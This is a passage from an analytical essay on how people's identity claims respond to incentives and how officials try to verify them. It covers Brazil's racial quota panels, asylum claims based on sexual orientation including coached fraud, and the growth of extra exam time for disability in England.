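Each student therefore had a rating and two statements about race, one from the application, where the answer could win a place, and one from an interview that had no effect on admission. Comparing them helps to separate reidentification from false claims. Suppose, hypothetically, that before the quota, 40 in every 100 students with a given skin tone told interviewers that they were black. After the quota, 50 do, and 60 wrote it on their application. Ten of the 60 gave a different answer in the interview, which suggests false claims. The rise from 40 to 50 in the interviews suggests that ten others had come to see themselves differently.

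Some students who had told the university they were black told the interviewers they were not, and these were more often students of intermediate skin tone. Students with the darkest skin became more likely to call themselves black to both the university and the interviewers. In *Endogenous Race in Brazil*, an earlier version of their research, Francis and Tannuri-Pianto (2010) likewise concluded that real changes of identity explained part of the rise in applicants and students who identified as non-white. Francis-Tan and Tannuri-Pianto later surveyed former students after university, when their answers could no longer help them gain admission, and found that the shift towards black and darker categories had persisted.

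There are reasons to be cautious about both results. A student might write "black" on a form where the word includes brown people and then say "brown" in conversation, and calling that a lie would be harsh. A student who lied to get a place might repeat the lie to a researcher. Since the quota admitted people because they identified as black, the later students would include more such people at any given skin tone, even if nobody had changed how they identified. The follow-up survey makes lying a less likely explanation but does not fully remove this selection problem.

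Despite the false claims, the quota reached the people it was meant for. The share of students with the darkest skin rose from 5.6 to 9 per cent. Zeidan and colleagues report that 40 per cent of the applicants who gained places through the quota came from families with monthly incomes of 1,500 reais or less, compared with 19 per cent of those who lost places to them.

### Caste in Punjab and race in the United States

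Brazil's racial boundaries are unusually loose, so people elsewhere may have less freedom to reidentify. Caste in colonial India seems hard to change, because people inherit it and their neighbours usually know it. The Punjab Alienation of Land Act of 1900 restricted land sales by members of listed "agricultural tribes" to anyone outside those groups. The British wanted to stop moneylenders from taking over peasants' land, but the law also gave people outside the listed castes a reason to claim they belonged to one.

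In *Identity-Based Policies and Identity Manipulation*, Cassan (2015) used colonial censuses to track the recorded size of castes. After the law, listed castes grew at the expense of unlisted ones, which is consistent with people changing labels to get access to land. Census totals cannot show whether a family had lied or had long had some claim to the higher-status name, but they do suggest that even a supposedly fixed category can gain members when access to land depends on it.

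Antman and Duncan (2015), in *Incentives to Identify*, studied American states that removed an incentive to identify with a minority by banning affirmative action. They used Census Bureau surveys to see which race people of mixed ancestry reported. After a ban, people whose minority ancestry had been an advantage became about 30 per cent less likely to identify with that minority. Part-Asian Americans may have believed that identifying as Asian would hurt their chances, and people with such a disincentive became about 20 per cent more likely to identify with their minority group after a ban.

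A general change in how Americans think about race does not easily explain the two opposite movements. Admissions officers don't see the survey answers, so few people would have had a reason to lie in them. Reported ancestry serves as a check here, as the photographs did in Brasília, but it is a weaker one because people also choose which ancestors to mention.

### When campaign money followed candidates' race

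Brazilian parties depend heavily on public money. A 2021 constitutional amendment made votes for women and for black and brown candidates count double when the state divides its two main party funds. The rule covers votes for the lower house of Congress from 2022 to 2030. If a party wins a million votes and 300,000 of them go to such candidates, the state treats it as having won 1.3 million. Separate rules, which began with court decisions in 2020, require parties to spend part of their campaign money on black and brown candidates. A party can respond to these rules by promoting more black and brown candidates or by asking its existing politicians to change the race they declare.

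Candidates were changing their declared race even before the amendment. In 2020 the *Washington Post* found that more than a quarter of that year's local candidates who had also run in 2016 had changed their answer. Nearly 17,000 had gone from white to brown and more than 14,000 from brown to white, so the net movement in the direction that the new money encouraged was only about 3,000. Much of the rest is probably noise, since party staff often fill in the forms and a person near the boundary may not give the same answer twice. The total number of changes is therefore weak evidence of cheating unless the number in each direction is also known.

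According to an analysis by the organisations Inesc and CommonData, reported in IstoÉ's *Candidaturas negras nas Eleições 2026 chegam a 49,8%* (2026), 49.8 per cent of candidates in the 2026 elections were black or brown. That is close to their share of the population, but the total could rise because parties recruited more black and brown candidates or because existing candidates changed their answers. Researchers therefore classified candidates for the lower house themselves, and judged 1,331 of those who had declared themselves black or brown to be white, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Um em cada três candidatos à Câmara se declara preto ou pardo* (2026).

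The 1,331 candidates were not necessarily all lying. Politicians tend to be prosperous and well dressed, and the photograph experiment suggests that success makes black people look whiter to others. But Moraes Silva and colleagues cite research in which Brazilians disagreed about who was brown and who was black but mostly agreed about who was white. Ambiguity alone therefore makes it hard to explain why so many candidates looked white.

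*A dança das autodeclarações raciais nas eleições* (Miguel, 2026) proposes that a panel should look at election candidates when they register, before any money has been paid. Universities and federal employers already use such panels.

### How a panel decides

The panels' work is officially called *heteroidentification*, meaning identification by someone else. Until 2016, most quotas relied on self-declaration. By then, black student groups and parts of the black movement had complained for years about white applicants using the quotas. Of 53 federal universities that answered a newspaper's questions in January 2018, 21 had received allegations of fraud and were investigating 595 students. Most of these students had their enrolment cancelled, but many returned after going to court.

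The government made panels compulsory for federal jobs in 2016 and told them to judge only a person's *phenotype*, or physical appearance, but did not explain how. A federal institute in Pará wrote a form for doubtful cases that covered the shape of the nose, lips, jaw and skull, and the colour of the gums. When the form became public, people accused the institute of reviving nineteenth-century race science. More detailed rules followed in 2018, partly because of the scandal.

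*Instrução Normativa Conjunta nº 261, de 27 de junho de 2025* (Diário Oficial da União, 2025) sets the current rules for federal jobs. A candidate declares her race when she registers and ticks a box if she wants to compete for the reserved vacancies. If she passes the earlier stages, she must appear before a panel, even if her marks are high enough for an open vacancy.

The panel has five members, who must have taken a course on racial equality and should differ in sex, colour and, if possible, region. The organisers publish the members' CVs but keep their names secret. The members normally see the candidate in person, and a camera films only her. She may not argue her case. Each member fills in a separate form without speaking to her or the other members, and the majority decides.

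Panel members may consider only how the candidate looks on the day of the assessment. They must ignore old photographs, documents and certificates from other panels that accepted her. The rules also exclude evidence about her ancestors and medical, dermatological, genetic and anthropological reports. The result applies only to that competition, so one ministry's panel may accept a candidate as black and another's may reject her a few months later.

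If the panel refuses her, she can appeal to three people who were not on it. They watch the film and read the panel's opinion and her written objections. If they also refuse her, she still wins if neither decision was unanimous, so one favourable vote out of five on the first panel and one out of three on appeal are enough.

This protects doubtful cases more than it may seem. The table shows the chances of three invented candidates, assuming members vote independently and every rejected candidate appeals.

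| Chance that any one member says yes | Accepted by the first panel | Accepted in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 93% |
| 20% | 6% | 39% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 4% |

If panel members voted independently, a candidate who divides opinion evenly would nearly always get through, and one whom almost everybody sees as white would nearly always fail. But their votes are not independent, because members take similar courses and those who hear the appeal have read the first panel's opinion. Candidates who divide opinion are therefore probably less protected in practice.

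A candidate refused by the panel stays in the open competition if her marks are high enough; otherwise she is eliminated. Refusal alone does not prove wrongdoing. If there are signs of fraud or bad faith, a separate inquiry follows, and she can lose the job even after she has started work.

In 2012 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the quotas at the University of Brasília, where a committee had checked applicants' photographs. In 2017 it upheld the quota for federal jobs and allowed officials to check self-declarations, provided that they respect candidates' dignity and give them a chance to defend themselves. The court did not define what a brown person looks like, and probably could not have.

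### Refusals and appeals

Nationally, panels reject about 10 per cent of claims, according to a 2019 press report cited by Zeidan and colleagues. The Federal University of Rio de Janeiro was much stricter when it used a panel for the first time in 2020. Moraes Silva and colleagues give the figures:

| Stage | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Accepted through racial quotas and called to the panel | 1,549 |
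| Attended | 1,270 |
| Refused at first | 306 |
| Appealed | 296 |
| Won the appeal | 98 |

The panel refused 24 per cent of the people it saw. One in three appeals succeeded, leaving about 16 per cent refused. Either the first panel was too harsh or the second was too lenient, but there is no way to tell which without an independent way to establish an applicant's colour. It is equally unclear why 279 people never came. Some probably knew they would fail, but others may have accepted a place elsewhere or been unable to face the interview.

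In 2007 the University of Brasília accepted one of two identical twins as black and refused the other, based on their photographs. It reversed the refusal after newspapers reported the story. An interview removes the problem of bad photographs, but people looking at the same face can still disagree.

Many of the disputes concern applicants who say they have always thought of themselves as brown. One was Alisson dos Santos Rodrigues, an 18-year-old from a small town in the state of São Paulo who had won a reserved place to study medicine at the state's leading university. According to The Brazilian Report, he travelled five hours to his first day of classes and learned that the university had cancelled his enrolment. He would have been the first in his family to study at a public university. The complaints continue, and *O impasse da heteroidentificação* (Lavocat, December 2026) reports on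 candidates for public jobs whom panels had refused and on the resulting debate about the criteria.

### The argument for judging appearance

Supporters of the panels argue that shopkeepers and police officers who discriminate in Brazil go by a person's appearance, not their ancestry. The sociologist Oracy Nogueira argued in the 1950s that Americans define blackness by origin and Brazilians by appearance. Frei David dos Santos, founder of the activist organisation Educafro, told a public hearing in 2015 that applicants misunderstood the quotas if they thought black genes were enough without a black appearance. In one campaign, black and brown students held up signs to ask whether having a white grandmother made them white. Activists use the term *afro-conveniência* for claiming a place through a distant black ancestor.

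There is some evidence for this view. A research project on race in Latin America found that skin colour, measured against a palette, was more closely linked to education, occupation and income than the racial category people chose for themselves. Supporters also argue that an administrator would check an applicant's income or school record, and has the same duty to check race when people outside the group are taking places reserved for it.

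Judging appearance alone also prevents applicants from being accepted because they tell a good story. An early panel accepted a blonde woman with light skin after she described having to straighten her hair to get a sales job. Someone with the same features who did not know how to talk about racism might have been rejected. Considering such stories would reward selective presentation, and better-educated applicants are likely to be best at it.

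Applicants adapt to the appearance rule too. When the diplomatic academy refused one student, he first cited his family, including a black grandfather. In his appeal he switched to evidence about his own appearance. He reported a 4 for his face and a 5 for his arms and legs on a dermatologists' scale of skin types, and listed celebrities with the same numbers. The current rules exclude both arguments.

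### The argument against

The critics include people who support quotas and accept that some check is necessary, such as Moraes Silva and colleagues. They point out that the black movement spent decades urging Brazilians of African descent not to pass as white, and that the panels now tell some of those who agreed that they are not black enough. The sociologist David Lehmann argues that a quota can lead people to understand their own disadvantage in racial terms for the first time, and that such people are not opportunists. The results from Brasília suggest that they exist. A panel looking at a silent candidate cannot tell whether the candidate is one of them or is claiming to be brown only to get a quota place.

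The critics also think the appearance rule changes the purpose of the quotas. Brazil included brown people because they, too, were shut out of good schools and jobs, partly because their parents and grandparents could earn little and had little to pass on. If a student's black grandfather never got a decent job, the family may still be poorer for it, whatever the student looks like. A panel that asks only whether strangers would discriminate against the student ignores that history. This objection is stronger for jobs than for federal universities, where the school and income rules already partly account for inherited disadvantage.

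The panels may also deter eligible applicants. People who are unsure of their colour may not want five strangers to decide it, and some candidates have publicly described sitting in silence before a panel as degrading. Google searches for *pardo* grew steadily after 2004, especially around 2016, when panels became compulsory for federal jobs, and people also searched for phrases such as "what is brown skin". At one university in the south, the number of black and brown applicants fell after panels began. Moraes Silva and colleagues do not consider this conclusive, and the fall could also mean that the panels deterred false claims. They suspect that poor brown students, whom the policy is meant to help, are more likely to stay away than confident middle-class ones.

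Which side is right depends partly on what the quota is for. If it is meant to counter discrimination by strangers, it makes sense to ask a few strangers what they see. If it is meant to repair disadvantages that families have passed down, appearance is only a rough guide. It is not clear from the laws which purpose the quotas serve. For jobs, where there is no income test, I expect self-declaration alone to attract more false claims, and some kind of check seems hard to avoid.

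In *Os desafios das comissões de heteroidentificação*, Miguel (2026) warns that without more research the panels could become a new source of injustice. Some of the necessary evidence should already exist, because each member of a federal job panel now records a judgement before hearing anyone else's. The forms could show how often a panel's five trained members disagree about the same applicant. The government must reassess the procedure in 2027, two years after it issued the decree.

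## Proving sexual orientation to win asylum

Officials who decide asylum claims sometimes have to judge whether a stranger is gay. Sexual orientation isn't visible, whereas members of a Brazilian quota panel can at least see the applicant's face. Wrongly refusing asylum may send the person back to prison or worse.

The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or "membership of a particular social group". Courts in many countries accept that gay people can be such a group. About 65 countries criminalise gay people and 12 allow the death penalty, according to Big Issue's *Is pretending to be gay an easy route to claim asylum?* Applicants need not have been persecuted already, because the claim depends on what would happen if they returned. But their fear is usually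 well founded only if they are gay or people at home believe they are.

Haider (2026) observes that a persecuted journalist can produce articles and a dissident can produce arrest records. A gay man from Iran, however, has probably spent years making sure that no such evidence exists. Some applicants have never told anyone they are gay before the asylum interview. The official therefore has little except the applicant's account, and can judge it only against some idea of how a gay person's account should sound.

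### What the courts have ruled out

Officials could once easily avoid the question of an applicant's sexual orientation by telling the applicant to go home and be discreet. A 2011 study, summarised in *Pride or Shame?* (Jansen 2019), found that at least seventeen European countries refused people on this ground. Jansen, who co-wrote the study, is a lawyer at COC Netherlands, a Dutch gay rights organisation.

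The UK Supreme Court ended the practice in Britain in July 2010, in *HJ (Iran) and HT (Cameroon)*. A crowd in Cameroon had attacked HT after a neighbour saw him kissing his partner in the garden. The Court of Appeal had decided that both men could go back because they could live discreetly and would find such a life reasonably tolerable. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, and Lord Rodger set out the test that tribunals should apply. A tribunal first decides whether the applicant is gay, or would be treated as gay by his persecutors, and whether gay people who lived openly in his country would face persecution. If so, he is a refugee if he would live openly there. If he would hide his sexuality, he is still a refugee if fear of persecution is a material reason, but not if he would hide it only because of social pressure, such as a wish not to upset his parents.

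Officials therefore cannot refuse a gay applicant on the grounds that he could stay safe by hiding his sexuality. The ruling does not explain how they should decide whether he is gay. As examples of living freely, Lord Rodger described gay men going to Kylie Minogue concerts and drinking brightly coloured cocktails. He called these "trivial stereotypical examples", but an official looking for a test could easily take them more seriously.

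The EU Court of Justice also rejected the demand that applicants conceal their sexual orientation, in *X, Y and Z* (2013). An official who wanted to refuse someone from a dangerous country now usually had to say that the applicant was not gay. Jansen describes this change in the Netherlands, where officials became more suspicious of individual applicants even as policy towards gay refugees became more lenient.

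*A, B and C* (2014) concerned three men whose claims to be gay the Dutch authorities had not believed. One had offered to take a test, and another had submitted a film of himself having sex with a man. The EU court forbade both kinds of proof, even when applicants volunteer them, because they violate human dignity. It also prohibited detailed questions about sexual practices. Officials do not have to accept an applicant's word, and they may ask questions based on stereotypes if they also consider his individual circumstances. But they may not decide a claim solely on stereotypes, such as whether he knows the names of gay organisations, or disbelieve him merely because he did not mention his orientation at the first opportunity.

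In *F* (2018), a psychologist in Hungary gave a Nigerian applicant three personality tests in which he had to draw a person in the rain, interpret inkblots and react to portraits of strangers. The Hungarian authorities found no fundamental contradictions in his account but rejected his claim because the psychologist could not confirm that he was gay. The EU court banned the use of such "projective" tests to judge sexual orientation because they intrude too far into private life. Officials may still use other expert reports if the methods respect the applicant's rights, but they may not rely on an expert's conclusion alone or treat it as binding.

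### What Dutch officials wanted to hear

After *A, B and C*, Dutch officials could no longer ask applicants about sex, so they asked about feelings instead. In new guidelines, the immigration service (IND) told them to look for a "process of awareness" and a "process of self-acceptance". Officials expected an applicant from a country hostile to homosexuality to have discovered his orientation gradually, struggled with it and come to terms with it, and to be able to describe this to them through an interpreter.

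Jansen searched the IND's files for decisions between October 2015 and March 2016. She found 267 applicants from 35 countries who said they were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, and read forty of the files in full. The IND granted asylum to 146 of the 267 applicants. Excluding refusals unrelated to the merits, such as those made because another EU country was responsible for the claim, the success rate was 63 per cent. Jansen had to leave out eight countries with too many applicants to check, including Syria, Iraq and Afghanistan, so this is not a national rate.

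The reasons for refusal differed sharply by country:

| Applicant's country | Refusals on the merits | Because officials did not believe the orientation or gender identity |
|---|---|---|
| Criminalises gay sex | 76 | 75 |
| Does not criminalise it | 9 | 1 |

When gay sex was legal in applicants' home countries, officials mostly believed them and refused them because their problems were not serious enough. Where it was a crime, disbelief was almost the only reason for refusal. More people may make false claims when being believed about their orientation is nearly enough to win asylum. Officials may also be readier to believe applicants when doing so does not commit them to granting asylum. There is no way to tell these explanations apart from the files.

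Applicants most often ran into difficulty because they did not describe an inner struggle. When officials asked one boy from an African country how discovering that he was gay had affected him, he replied that his brother often hit him. Officials did not believe applicants who were simply happy about the discovery. Many people in the files said that they had never had a problem with themselves, only with their families and neighbours. Education seemed to make a considerable difference, since people with little schooling found it hard to talk about their feelings as abstractly as the questions required.

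Officials also expected applicants to know about gay organisations and the exact criminal law at home, although a person in hiding may have good reason to avoid both. In the University of Birmingham's study *Queer asylum seekers in the UK system face danger and abuse*, one service provider had heard of applicants who had to recognise the LGBT flag, and of others who were told by officials that they didn't look gay. This evidence is second-hand, but decisions elsewhere make it plausible. The Nation's *Europe Is Telling Gay Asylum Seekers They Are Not Gay Enough* reports that an Austrian official refused an applicant and wrote that nothing in his walk, behaviour or clothing suggested he was gay. Few officials would now write this down, but Jansen suspects that looks and manner of speaking still influence some decisions without appearing in the file.

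When applicants offered a relationship as evidence, officials expected to hear about love and deep feelings, and those who talked mainly about sex or friendship risked disbelief. Officials also doubted people who had taken risks to meet a partner in a dangerous country, assuming that a real gay person would have been more careful.

In *To be or not to be LGBTI asylum seeker in the Netherlands*, an interview with the refugee organisation ECRE, Jansen said that British, Swedish and Norwegian practice seemed to rely on similar stereotypes. But she had done no comparative research, so the Dutch percentages should not be applied to those countries.

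### New instructions and old questions

The Dutch minister responsible for asylum accepted the main criticism in 2018. New instructions dropped the two "processes" and told officials to look for an "authentic story". They also warned against "standard answers", without explaining what these were. When Jansen asked a group of IND interviewers and decision-makers whether they had ever heard standard answers from gay applicants, nobody responded.

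The IND refused to open its files for Jansen's follow-up to *Pride or Shame?* (2023), so she read forty case files sent by fourteen asylum lawyers. The lawyers probably chose their more troubling or interesting cases, so the sample cannot be used to calculate a refusal rate. The files do show that the old expectations remained, though often in different words. Officials still asked about awareness and acceptance and still called the answers vague. Applicants could fail by not mentioning shame or by describing it in the same words as everyone else. One lawyer complained that "shame" and "sadness" were no longer enough and that applicants had to give such terms more substance, which the lawyer considered impossible.

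A poorly educated man from Asia, whom Jansen calls Greg, told officials that he didn't feel for girls what he felt for boys. When they asked him to explain, he compared girls to a food he had never eaten. An official called his statements vague and meaningless. In a later interview, Greg said he had spent seven years in the Netherlands trying to prove who he was. A court dismissed his fourth claim too. His file seemed authentic to Jansen, but she had no independent way to check it either.

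### Difference, stigma, shame and harm

In Britain, the barrister S. Chelvan devised a well-known interview model to replace crude questions. It is called DSSH, for *difference, stigma, shame and harm*. Interviewers ask when the applicant first felt different, how he learned that others disapproved, how this affected his view of himself and what he feared would happen if they found out. The questions should be open, and the applicant does not have to describe sex or know the name of a nightclub. In 2012 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, likewise advised officials to explore feelings of difference, stigma and shame instead of sexual practices.

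This was a clear improvement on asking for a film. The questions also make some sense, because someone who grows up gay in a hostile place will often notice that he is different and learn to be afraid. But an official who has to justify a refusal can treat these common experiences as if every gay person had them. Haider argues that the model relies on a Western account of how people come to understand themselves as gay. In some places, people may desire others of their own sex without having a name for it or thinking of it as an identity. They may also have felt no shame, because nobody had told them that their desire was shameful.

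Haider gives no interview data for this claim, but the Dutch files support part of it. Some applicants in those files described fear and violence but no shame. In the model's terms, they had experienced difference, stigma and harm, so an official who required all four elements would have refused them. UNHCR appears to have stopped supporting such models. Jansen quotes its 2021 plan to revise the 2012 guidelines and "avoid adopting any model" for judging credibility.

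The model's four words are also easy to learn, and a dishonest adviser can use a published list of good interview questions to rehearse answers with a client.

### Claims for sale

Some advisers do coach clients in this way. In April 2026 the BBC published an investigation in which undercover reporters posed as students from Pakistan and Bangladesh whose British visas were about to expire. According to the opening of the report, included in Practice Source's *Legal advisers help migrants pose as gay to get asylum*, one law firm charged up to £7,000 for a fabricated claim and said the chance of refusal was very low. An adviser boasted of more than 17 years' experience with false claims and said she could find someone to pretend to have had sex with the client.

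Stewart (2026), in *U.K. says arrestees helped straight Bangladeshi asylum-seekers pretend to be gay*, quotes more details from the BBC. One adviser offered a "comprehensive package" that included photographs in gay clubs. At an event run by a gay community group, a man told the undercover reporter that nobody there was gay. The adviser denied offering to fabricate evidence and blamed a misunderstanding. The group's founder said that the group did not support invented evidence and that deciding who was gay was not its job.

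On 6 October 2026, immigration officers arrested two people in London on suspicion of fraud and immigration offences, and a third on suspicion of being in the country illegally. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, suspected a network linked to a different community group of selling letters of support, staged photographs and statements from supposed partners for between £1,000 and £4,500. Its caseworkers had noticed similar patterns in the claims, and it was reviewing more than 100. The arrests do not prove guilt, but immigration judges had already called the group's evidence unreliable and found that one applicant's photographs were staged, and those findings do not depend on the police investigation.

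People who help gay refugees acknowledge that the trade exists. Law Centres Network's *The BBC investigation, the broken asylum system* (2026) calls the abuse "real and serious" and says that it harms genuine gay refugees. The campaigner Peter Tatchell told the magazine Scene that his foundation was overwhelmed in 2025 by a surge of applicants it believed were fake. This is an impression, but a gay rights campaigner has no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

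Some of the alleged warning signs also occur in genuine cases. The Home Office said that the London group often vouched for men who declared themselves gay only after officials had refused their claims for asylum on political grounds, in one case nine years after the original claim. Such a delay is sometimes a good reason for suspicion, but Jansen describes a man from Iraq who told the IND that he was gay only in his third procedure. He had married under family pressure and had four children, and his wife, whom officials interviewed separately, confirmed his account. Another Iraqi had not known that being gay could be a reason for asylum. Officials who treated late disclosure as proof of fraud would have refused both, and *A, B and C* forbids them to treat it that way.

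### How many claims are false

Nobody knows what share of these claims is false. Big Issue states that they make up only 2 or 3 per cent of British asylum applications and that there is no evidence of widespread fraud among them. Their small share limits how much such fraud could affect the asylum system as a whole, but it does not show how many of the claims are genuine. A spokesperson for the charity Micro Rainbow told the magazine that rogue advisers only enrich themselves, but a Home Office investigator told the BBC that some of the fake applications had "undoubtedly" succeeded. This seems very likely, given the judges' findings and the caseworkers' difficulty in checking anyone's account.

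The official statistics do not settle the matter. According to the Home Office, the British authorities in 2023 accepted 62 per cent of claims in which sexual orientation was part of the basis, compared with 67 per cent of others. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2025) puts the number of successful claims at 2,133 and says that these were still the latest data in November 2025, so the figures predate the surge that Tatchell described.

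Even recent figures would not provide a fraud rate. The 38 per cent of applicants whom officials refused include genuine ones, and the 62 per cent whom they accepted may include impostors. The Home Office also warns that some of those accepted may have won protection for a different reason, while other gay refugees never mention their orientation. Refusal rates can also change because the law changes. The Nationality and Borders Act 2022 made British officials decide whether an applicant is more likely than not to have the characteristic he claims. Previously, a reasonable likelihood was enough. The acceptance rate for asylum claims of all kinds fell from 77 per cent in 2022 to 48 per cent in the year to June 2025. EIN's *Grant rate for asylum claims falls below 50%* attributes this largely to the new standard, so the fall is almost no evidence of how many applicants are lying.

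After anonymous tips that Ugandans were falsely claiming to be gay, a working group at the Dutch immigration service (IND) screened 253 Ugandans who had already received asylum because of their sexual orientation. The group came to suspect that many of their stories were made up, partly because they resembled one another, but the IND withdrew only one permit. More than one of the 253 may have lied, since the government has to prove that someone gave false information before it can withdraw a permit. The resemblance is also ambiguous evidence, because people may tell similar stories if they had the same coach or if they fled the same police force.

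The suspicion still had consequences. The acceptance rate for Ugandan asylum claims of all kinds fell from about 50 per cent in 2015 to 29 per cent in 2018. Only one of the ten Ugandans in Jansen's follow-up sample received asylum. Uganda persecutes gay people severely, so one would expect many Ugandans to apply for asylum as gay even if most of them were telling the truth.

In Colombia, researchers could compare poverty scores with surveys that had no effect on benefits. No comparable data exist on asylum seekers' sexual orientation, and anyone who wins asylum by lying about it has every reason never to correct the record.

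### When everyone knows the script

It makes sense for a gay applicant who did struggle with shame to emphasize it, and any decent lawyer would recommend this kind of selective presentation. An applicant who never felt ashamed is in a worse position. He can tell the truth and risk refusal, or invent shame to convince officials of his true orientation. If they catch the lie, they will probably not believe he is gay either.

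Jane, an illiterate woman from an African country, initially told Dutch officials that she had not gone through any process, and they did not believe she was a lesbian. In a later interview, an official asked how she could have accepted herself when her religion and everyone around her disapproved. She replied that she had had a hard time and had thought she was sick. The IND eventually granted her asylum. Her new answer may well have been true. She also had a letter from COC and a medical report on the scars from her torture, and nobody can say how much the answer contributed to the decision. But an applicant who read her file would know what kind of answer to give.

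A hypothetical example shows how the evidence changes as more applicants learn what story officials expect. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants are gay and 200 are not, and officials accept everyone who tells a convincing story of inner struggle.

| Who knows the script | Gay applicants who tell the story | Other applicants who tell it | Gay share of those accepted | Gay share of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
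| Nobody | 560 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 97% | 57% |
| Only the impostors | 560 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 76% | 92% |
| Everyone | 720 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 80% | 80% |

At first the story is useful evidence, although officials who rely on it refuse 240 gay people. Once impostors have coaches, the story points the wrong way, because an applicant who tells it is less likely to be gay than one who does not. If gay applicants then learn it too, fewer of them lose their cases, but the story no longer distinguishes anyone. Officials would do just as well to draw lots. The 80 gay applicants they still refuse are probably those with the worst advice or the least schooling. (A later section treats the cost that such a rule imposes on genuine members as a formal quantity.)

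Real officials do not rely on a single story, and they catch some coached applicants by spotting contradictions or staged photographs. Haider still doubts that stricter criteria would help, because they would make the script more specific and so easier to teach. This seems right for criteria about feelings and general knowledge, but less convincing for facts that officials can check with someone else.

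Jansen would prefer officials to rely on the applicant's own statement of his orientation and concentrate on what he fears at home. This would spare gay applicants from having to perform, but it would also let impostors claim to be gay without coaching. Haider also wants officials to assess the risk of persecution and let applicants keep more of their inner lives private. This works well when the police have arrested an applicant or a crowd has attacked him, because the official can examine those events, but less well when he has hidden successfully. The danger he faces then depends on whether he is gay, so the official still has to answer Lord Rodger's first question.

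Evidence from a partner is hard to rehearse. An adviser can sell an applicant a letter from a supposed boyfriend, but it's much harder to fake several years in a shared home, particularly if officials interview the two people separately. Two men in Jansen's follow-up, Bernard and Ian, finally won asylum after officials heard about their lives with Dutch-based partners. Since 2018, the instructions have allowed officials to interview a partner in exceptional cases, but officials did not do so in any of the forty files, although lawyers asked several times. Such interviews would not help an applicant who has never dared to have a partner.

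## Disability diagnoses and extra time in exams

Asylum officials often have little to go on except the applicant's own account, whereas a student who wants extra exam time can usually produce a document signed by a teacher, psychologist or doctor. But the signer often relied heavily on what the student said about concentrating, reading or panicking, and so still had to judge the student's account of what goes on in their head.

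### From a diagnosis to extra time

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a disability is a physical or mental impairment with a substantial and long-term negative effect on a person's ability to do normal daily activities. Schools, universities and exam boards must make "reasonable adjustments" for disabled students. The most common adjustment in exams is 25 per cent extra time, or 30 minutes on a two-hour paper.

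The *Regulatory report* (2025) from Ofqual, England's exam regulator, explains how students get extra time in GCSEs and A levels, the main school exams at 16 and 18. The school decides what a student needs, based partly on how the student normally works in class. It then gathers evidence and applies to the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), through which the exam boards run the system. JCQ's inspectors check some schools afterwards. A diagnosis of anxiety or ADHD therefore helps, but the school must also show that the student needs the time. Some students who are not disabled also qualify, for instance because of a temporary injury.

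Universities make their own decisions about exam adjustments. At Cambridge, a committee awards them based on a formal diagnosis, JCQ paperwork or a support document from the university's disability centre, according to Boyce in *'Exam adjustments are awarded on a one-size-fits-all basis.' Discuss*.

The United States has no single system for granting extra time. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires colleges and testing companies to accommodate disabled people, and Congress amended it in 2008 so that courts would interpret "disability" broadly. School pupils usually get extra time through a plan drawn up by the school. College students apply to a disability office, which has its own rules about documents, and the company that runs an admissions test decides who gets extra time on it. Families who can afford it often pay a psychologist for a report, which they can use for several of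 these applications.

### How many students get extra time

England's official figures on extra time in exams were wrong for years. They showed three in ten pupils getting extra time in 2023–24, according to Chantler-Hicks in *Ofqual probe finds exam extra time figures wrong for years*. In July 2025, Ofqual withdrew ten years of these statistics, which had included students who held an arrangement but sat no exams that year and had counted some students twice.

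The replacement, Ofqual's *Access arrangements for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), gives ranges. The lower figure covers students who definitely took assessments that year, and the upper one adds records that may be duplicates or belong to another year. For 2023–24 the range is 14.7 to 20.6 per cent, well below three in ten. These are the figures for 2024–25:

| Students taking GCSEs, AS or A levels in England | Share with 25% extra time |
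|---|---|
| All | 16.6–25.5% |
| State-funded secondary schools | 14.6–22.0% |
| Independent (private) schools and colleges | 22.4–32.1% |

Ofqual expects the upper figures to fall when it has another year of exam records to compare, but the ranges are already narrow enough to show that arrangements have become more common. The share of students with at least one arrangement of any kind rose from 7.9–14.6 per cent in 2016–17 to 18.0–27.7 per cent in 2024–25, so the lowest possible figure for the later year is above the highest for the earlier one. The ranges also show a gap between private and state schools, though only 0.4 percentage points separate the two ranges (22.0 and 22.4 per cent). *The growing gap between private and state students on exam time* (Tes, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the gap had since widened, based on new Ofqual data.

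At Cambridge, 24 per cent of students sat adjusted exams in the Easter term of 2025. The United States has no national exam regulator to produce a comparable count. In the opinion article *When half the class is disabled, what does disability mean?*, Alpert (2026) describes the number of American students with accommodations as "skyrocketing" and argues that the reason goes beyond people gaming the system. The English evidence is much better and points to the same conclusion.

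### Better recognition of real need

The least troubling explanation is that schools now notice students they used to miss. ADHD is a plausible example, because doctors long looked for it mainly in boys, and many women and adults went undiagnosed.

Ofqual compared extra time with the government's figures for special educational needs, a broader label that schools use for pupils who need additional support. In the types of school and college where students may take these exams, 21.0 per cent of pupils had such needs, which is within the range for extra time. Both figures have risen in recent years. Ofqual also found no systemic evidence of misuse when it investigated the faulty statistics, but it was checking for data errors and did not reassess individual students.

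The comparison makes it unlikely that large numbers of students with no recognised difficulty are getting extra time. But the same school often identifies the special need and applies for the extra time, so the two are not independent evidence. A school that is too generous in identifying needs will probably also be too generous in applying for extra time.

### Wider definitions and less stigma

Psychiatrists have also made some diagnoses easier to get. In the 2013 revision of its diagnostic manual, the American Psychiatric Association raised the age before which some ADHD symptoms must have appeared from 7 to 12, and reduced the number of current symptoms an adult needs from six to five. A student who had just missed the old definition could meet the new one without any change in behaviour.

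This probably accounts for some of the growth, but a single revision in 2013 does not easily explain why the English figures were still rising more than ten years later. Changes in informal definitions may matter more. Psychologists use the term "concept creep" when ideas such as trauma and disorder expand to cover milder experiences, which can continue for years without a new manual.

Reduced stigma would make more students willing to ask, including many who were always entitled to extra time. The best British evidence comes from an annual survey by Disabled Students UK, which Dickinson (2026) analyses in *Universities need to get a grip on reasonable adjustments*. The survey received more than 1,100 responses from students at over 110 universities and colleges. Nearly 70 per cent had heard staff say that it was all right to need support, and over three years fewer and fewer reported staff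 treating adjustments as "mere suggestions". But most of these students were already getting help, so the survey provides little evidence about students who are still too ashamed to ask, who would be the best people to consult about stigma.

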